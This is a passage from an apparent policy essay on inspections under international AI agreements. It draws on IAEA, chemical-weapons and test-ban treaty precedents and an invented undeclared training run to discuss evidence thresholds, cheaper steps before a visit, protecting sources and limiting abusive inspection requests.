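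The IAEA's case was strong because it started from the agency's own measurements, and pictures were needed only to show where to look. In the invented case, the nearest equivalent is the released model, because any government can test it. However, there are more lawful explanations for a strong model than for mismatched plutonium samples. The IAEA could also wait longer than an AI inspectorate could, because separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves, by its estimate, about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is hard to remove without trace. Seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal request, which is long enough to complete seven 29-day training runs.

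### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant underground at Kumchang-ri. The military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working there. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for such a plant, and some thought dams and a pipeline would cool a reactor. North Korea said it stored food there and at first demanded $300 million for access.

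In March 1999 the United States and North Korea agreed on a visit. The agreement also allowed further visits and committed the United States to take a step towards better political and economic relations. North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about $300 million.

A team of 14 Americans visited the site in May. Over three days they measured and filmed all the underground areas at their own pace. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report, which describes tunnels of almost entirely bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US government concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and was unsuitable for a reactor. A second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000.

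The crew and the soil were dependent indicators, because any large military tunnel needs an experienced crew and produces a lot of soil.

The visit was still useful. According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration had called it essential to preserving the 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's known plutonium programme. Clearing a compliant state can therefore have its own benefit, which the inspectorate should subtract from *C*. If this halves *C* when *B* and *C* would otherwise be equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. The visit also caused embarrassment, which counts against this benefit. The Acronym Institute reports that North Korea's news agency announced that the site was "nothing but an empty tunnel".

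The American inspectors at Kumchang-ri in North Korea could draw a firm conclusion when they found only bare tunnels, because a working reactor can't be removed quickly without leaving traces. An empty hall with power and cooling would be much weaker evidence for AI inspectors, because its owner could have removed 10,000 chips the week before. Inspectors also need a right to return, because an empty site can be put to use after they leave. Critics of the Kumchang-ri inspections noted that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later.

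### Who can order an inspection

In the North Korean case, the IAEA's own staff requested the inspection. Other treaties let a member state request one, and they differ in how easily the other members can block the request.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so it proceeds if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it.

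As far as the public record shows, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after the chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing three Syrian sites. It also questions the choice of one of those targets. An inspection would have been a far less damaging way to act on doubtful evidence than bombing.

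Governments still seem to prefer other procedures. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine and called on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, to identify those responsible. Britain also asked Sudan, where there were allegations of chemical attacks too, to complete a national investigation. Both requests are in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. An accuser may worry that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return. A right to inspect is therefore of little use if a government must publicly accuse another each time it requests an inspection.

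The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, makes inspections harder to start. Any member state may request an inspection of an area up to 1,000 square kilometres, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve it. Twenty-two council members can therefore block a request by voting against it or abstaining.

Each council member will have its own view of *B* and *C*. Under the test-ban rule, a request at 62% succeeds only if at least 30 members have thresholds below 62%. This assumes that members accept the calculation and vote on the evidence, which allies of the accused state may not do. The chemical rule would probably suit an AI agreement better, because a training run leaves little time to assemble a majority.

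### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not technical calculations. Inspections also gave the other side opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

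A simple calculation suggests that the number of inspections was only part of the problem. Suppose there were 40 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them was a test, and nobody could tell which was most likely to be the test. Three inspections would find it 7.5% of the time, and seven would find it 17.5% of the time. If better analysis narrowed the list to ten, three inspections would find it 30% of the time, so the analysis would help more than four extra inspections.

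Under a quota, each visit also uses up a chance to inspect another site. An inspectorate with three visits a year should add that loss to *C*, which raises its threshold, and keep a visit in reserve for a stronger case.

### Cheaper steps before a visit

An inspectorate can do several things that cost less than a visit. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of increasing severity. The inspectorate can first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then check the suspected organisation more intensively, for example by interviewing more of its staff. After that, it can ask for access it would not normally have. In an emergency, it can demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, though this could be very expensive.

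Cheap steps are worth taking at lower probabilities. Suppose that *B* equals *C* for a visit, and that questioning the state costs a twentieth as much and brings a fifth of the benefit. The threshold for asking questions is then

0.05 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 20%.

At 34%, the inspectorate should ask questions but not request a visit.

Asking a state questions also gives it a chance to hide evidence. Satellite pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed workers covering the North Korean waste site while the IAEA was still discussing the inconsistencies. An AI inspectorate should therefore first ask the operator to preserve its logs, stored models and chips, and should set a deadline for answers. The OPCW made a similar request in Syria after learning of undeclared items at a military base. It had to postpone its visit in 2025 for security reasons, but had advised the authorities to keep the items safe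 where they were (OPCW 2026). Inspectors went in January 2026, by agreement and without a challenge inspection. This worked with a cooperative government. A hostile one could ignore the request, although destroying logs after receiving it would itself be suspicious.

In the invented case, the inspectorate asks the state for an order to preserve records at the 12-megawatt site. It also asks who operates the building, where the unmatched shipments went, and whether the laboratory will submit its model's weights for testing. It allows one week for a response. If a cloud company shows that it owns the site and has served customers there continuously, a visit may be unnecessary.

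### What a request should contain

If the answers do not resolve the case, the inspectorate needs a written request that others can check. For the invented case, it would contain:

- The claim. Between two stated dates, someone under the state's jurisdiction carried out a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP without declaring it, probably at the 12-megawatt site.
- Each sign, with its source and likelihood ratio: 4 for the public model, 4 for the utility's data and the satellite images together, and 5 for the insider's report and the trade records together.
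- The lawful explanations that the inspectorate tested, and how, including the checks that turned up nothing suspicious.
- The dependence between signs, with the uncorrected 90% beside the corrected 62%.
- Dissent, such as the forensics analyst whose lower ratio for the model would give 45%.
- What access would settle, and which results would end the matter.

The last item determines what inspectors may do on site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that data-centre inspectors could compare chip identifiers with declared inventories, read the chips' activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for tampering. They also warn that an operator could hide hardware or doctor the logs. The request could therefore cover the identifiers of all chips on site, the logs for the month in question and interviews with the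 people on duty. If the chips arrived after the suspected run, or if intact logs show only customer traffic, the inspectorate would drop its suspicion of the building but would still have to consider whether the run took place elsewhere.

The request should include any dissent, because council members would otherwise learn of it from the accused state. Including it also shows them how the decision depends on a disputed number. If *B* equals *C* and proof is certain, an inspection is justified at 62% but not at 45%.

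### Showing evidence without exposing its source

A detailed inspection request could endanger the engineer. According to the calculation behind her report, about 80 people would know of the run. If the request mentioned the date of a cooling failure that only the night shift saw, the state might need to question just four of them. The inspectorate can avoid this by asking for the whole month's records and checking that date on its own.

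Without her report and the trade records that depend on it, the probability is just under 25%, below even the lowest threshold. Protecting her completely would therefore leave the inspectorate without a strong enough case, unless some people outside the inspectorate can see the withheld evidence.

The IAEA faced this problem in 1993 and showed the satellite pictures to its Board in a closed session. A participant in an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recalls that the Board had never received such a presentation. The images of the waste site before and after the landscaping were enough to persuade the Board. But a closed session works only if the members keep the secret, and the accused state or its allies may sit on the board.

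A smaller panel is safer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes assessors who would examine sensitive material in a facility that both sides monitor, and answer each question only with yes or no. They might have to accept restrictions afterwards, such as a multi-year ban on working for any state or leading AI company. The panel could confirm that the engineer had access to the site and that her account contains details she could not have read in a newspaper. It should see the original evidence and any doubts about her, because a yes based on a summary would only repeat the inspectorate's opinion.

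If a government gives a rival even a bare estimate, such as that one of the rival's buildings draws 12 megawatts, the rival learns how well that government can monitor the rival's electricity grid. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could put their figures into a secure computer that reports only whether they match, though they caution that someone could still extract secrets with a carefully chosen question. A simpler method is to use secret intelligence to choose a location and then buy a commercial image of it. The inspectorate can publish the image, but the ratio it assigns to the image must account for how many other places it searched.

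The inspected state has secrets as well. An inspector who reads a month of logs to measure the size of a run may also learn how a laboratory trains its best models. Better protection for these secrets lowers *C*. *War on the Rocks* calls for "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from anything else they might learn. The state should also be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a capable government.

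### Repeated requests as harassment

A rival could exploit this by making repeated inspection requests to collect secrets or interrupt a competitor's work. One defence is a quota, such as the 18 inspections a year that New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, allowed each side. Another is to penalise abuse. Under the test-ban treaty, if a state's request was frivolous or abusive, the Executive Council can charge it for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

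The inspectorate can also require new evidence for a second visit. If inspectors reached the 12-megawatt site within a week and found nothing, the probability of a run would fall from 62% to about 43%, so a second request based on the same file would not meet a 50% threshold. New testimony or newly found chips could justify another visit, but another photograph of the same cooling equipment should not.

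Penalties should apply only to requests made in bad faith. At a threshold of 50%, even an inspectorate that judges probabilities perfectly could be wrong in nearly half of its weakest cases. If each of those mistakes brought a fine or a suspension, governments would have one more reason not to use their right to request inspections, as they have not used the similar right for chemical weapons.
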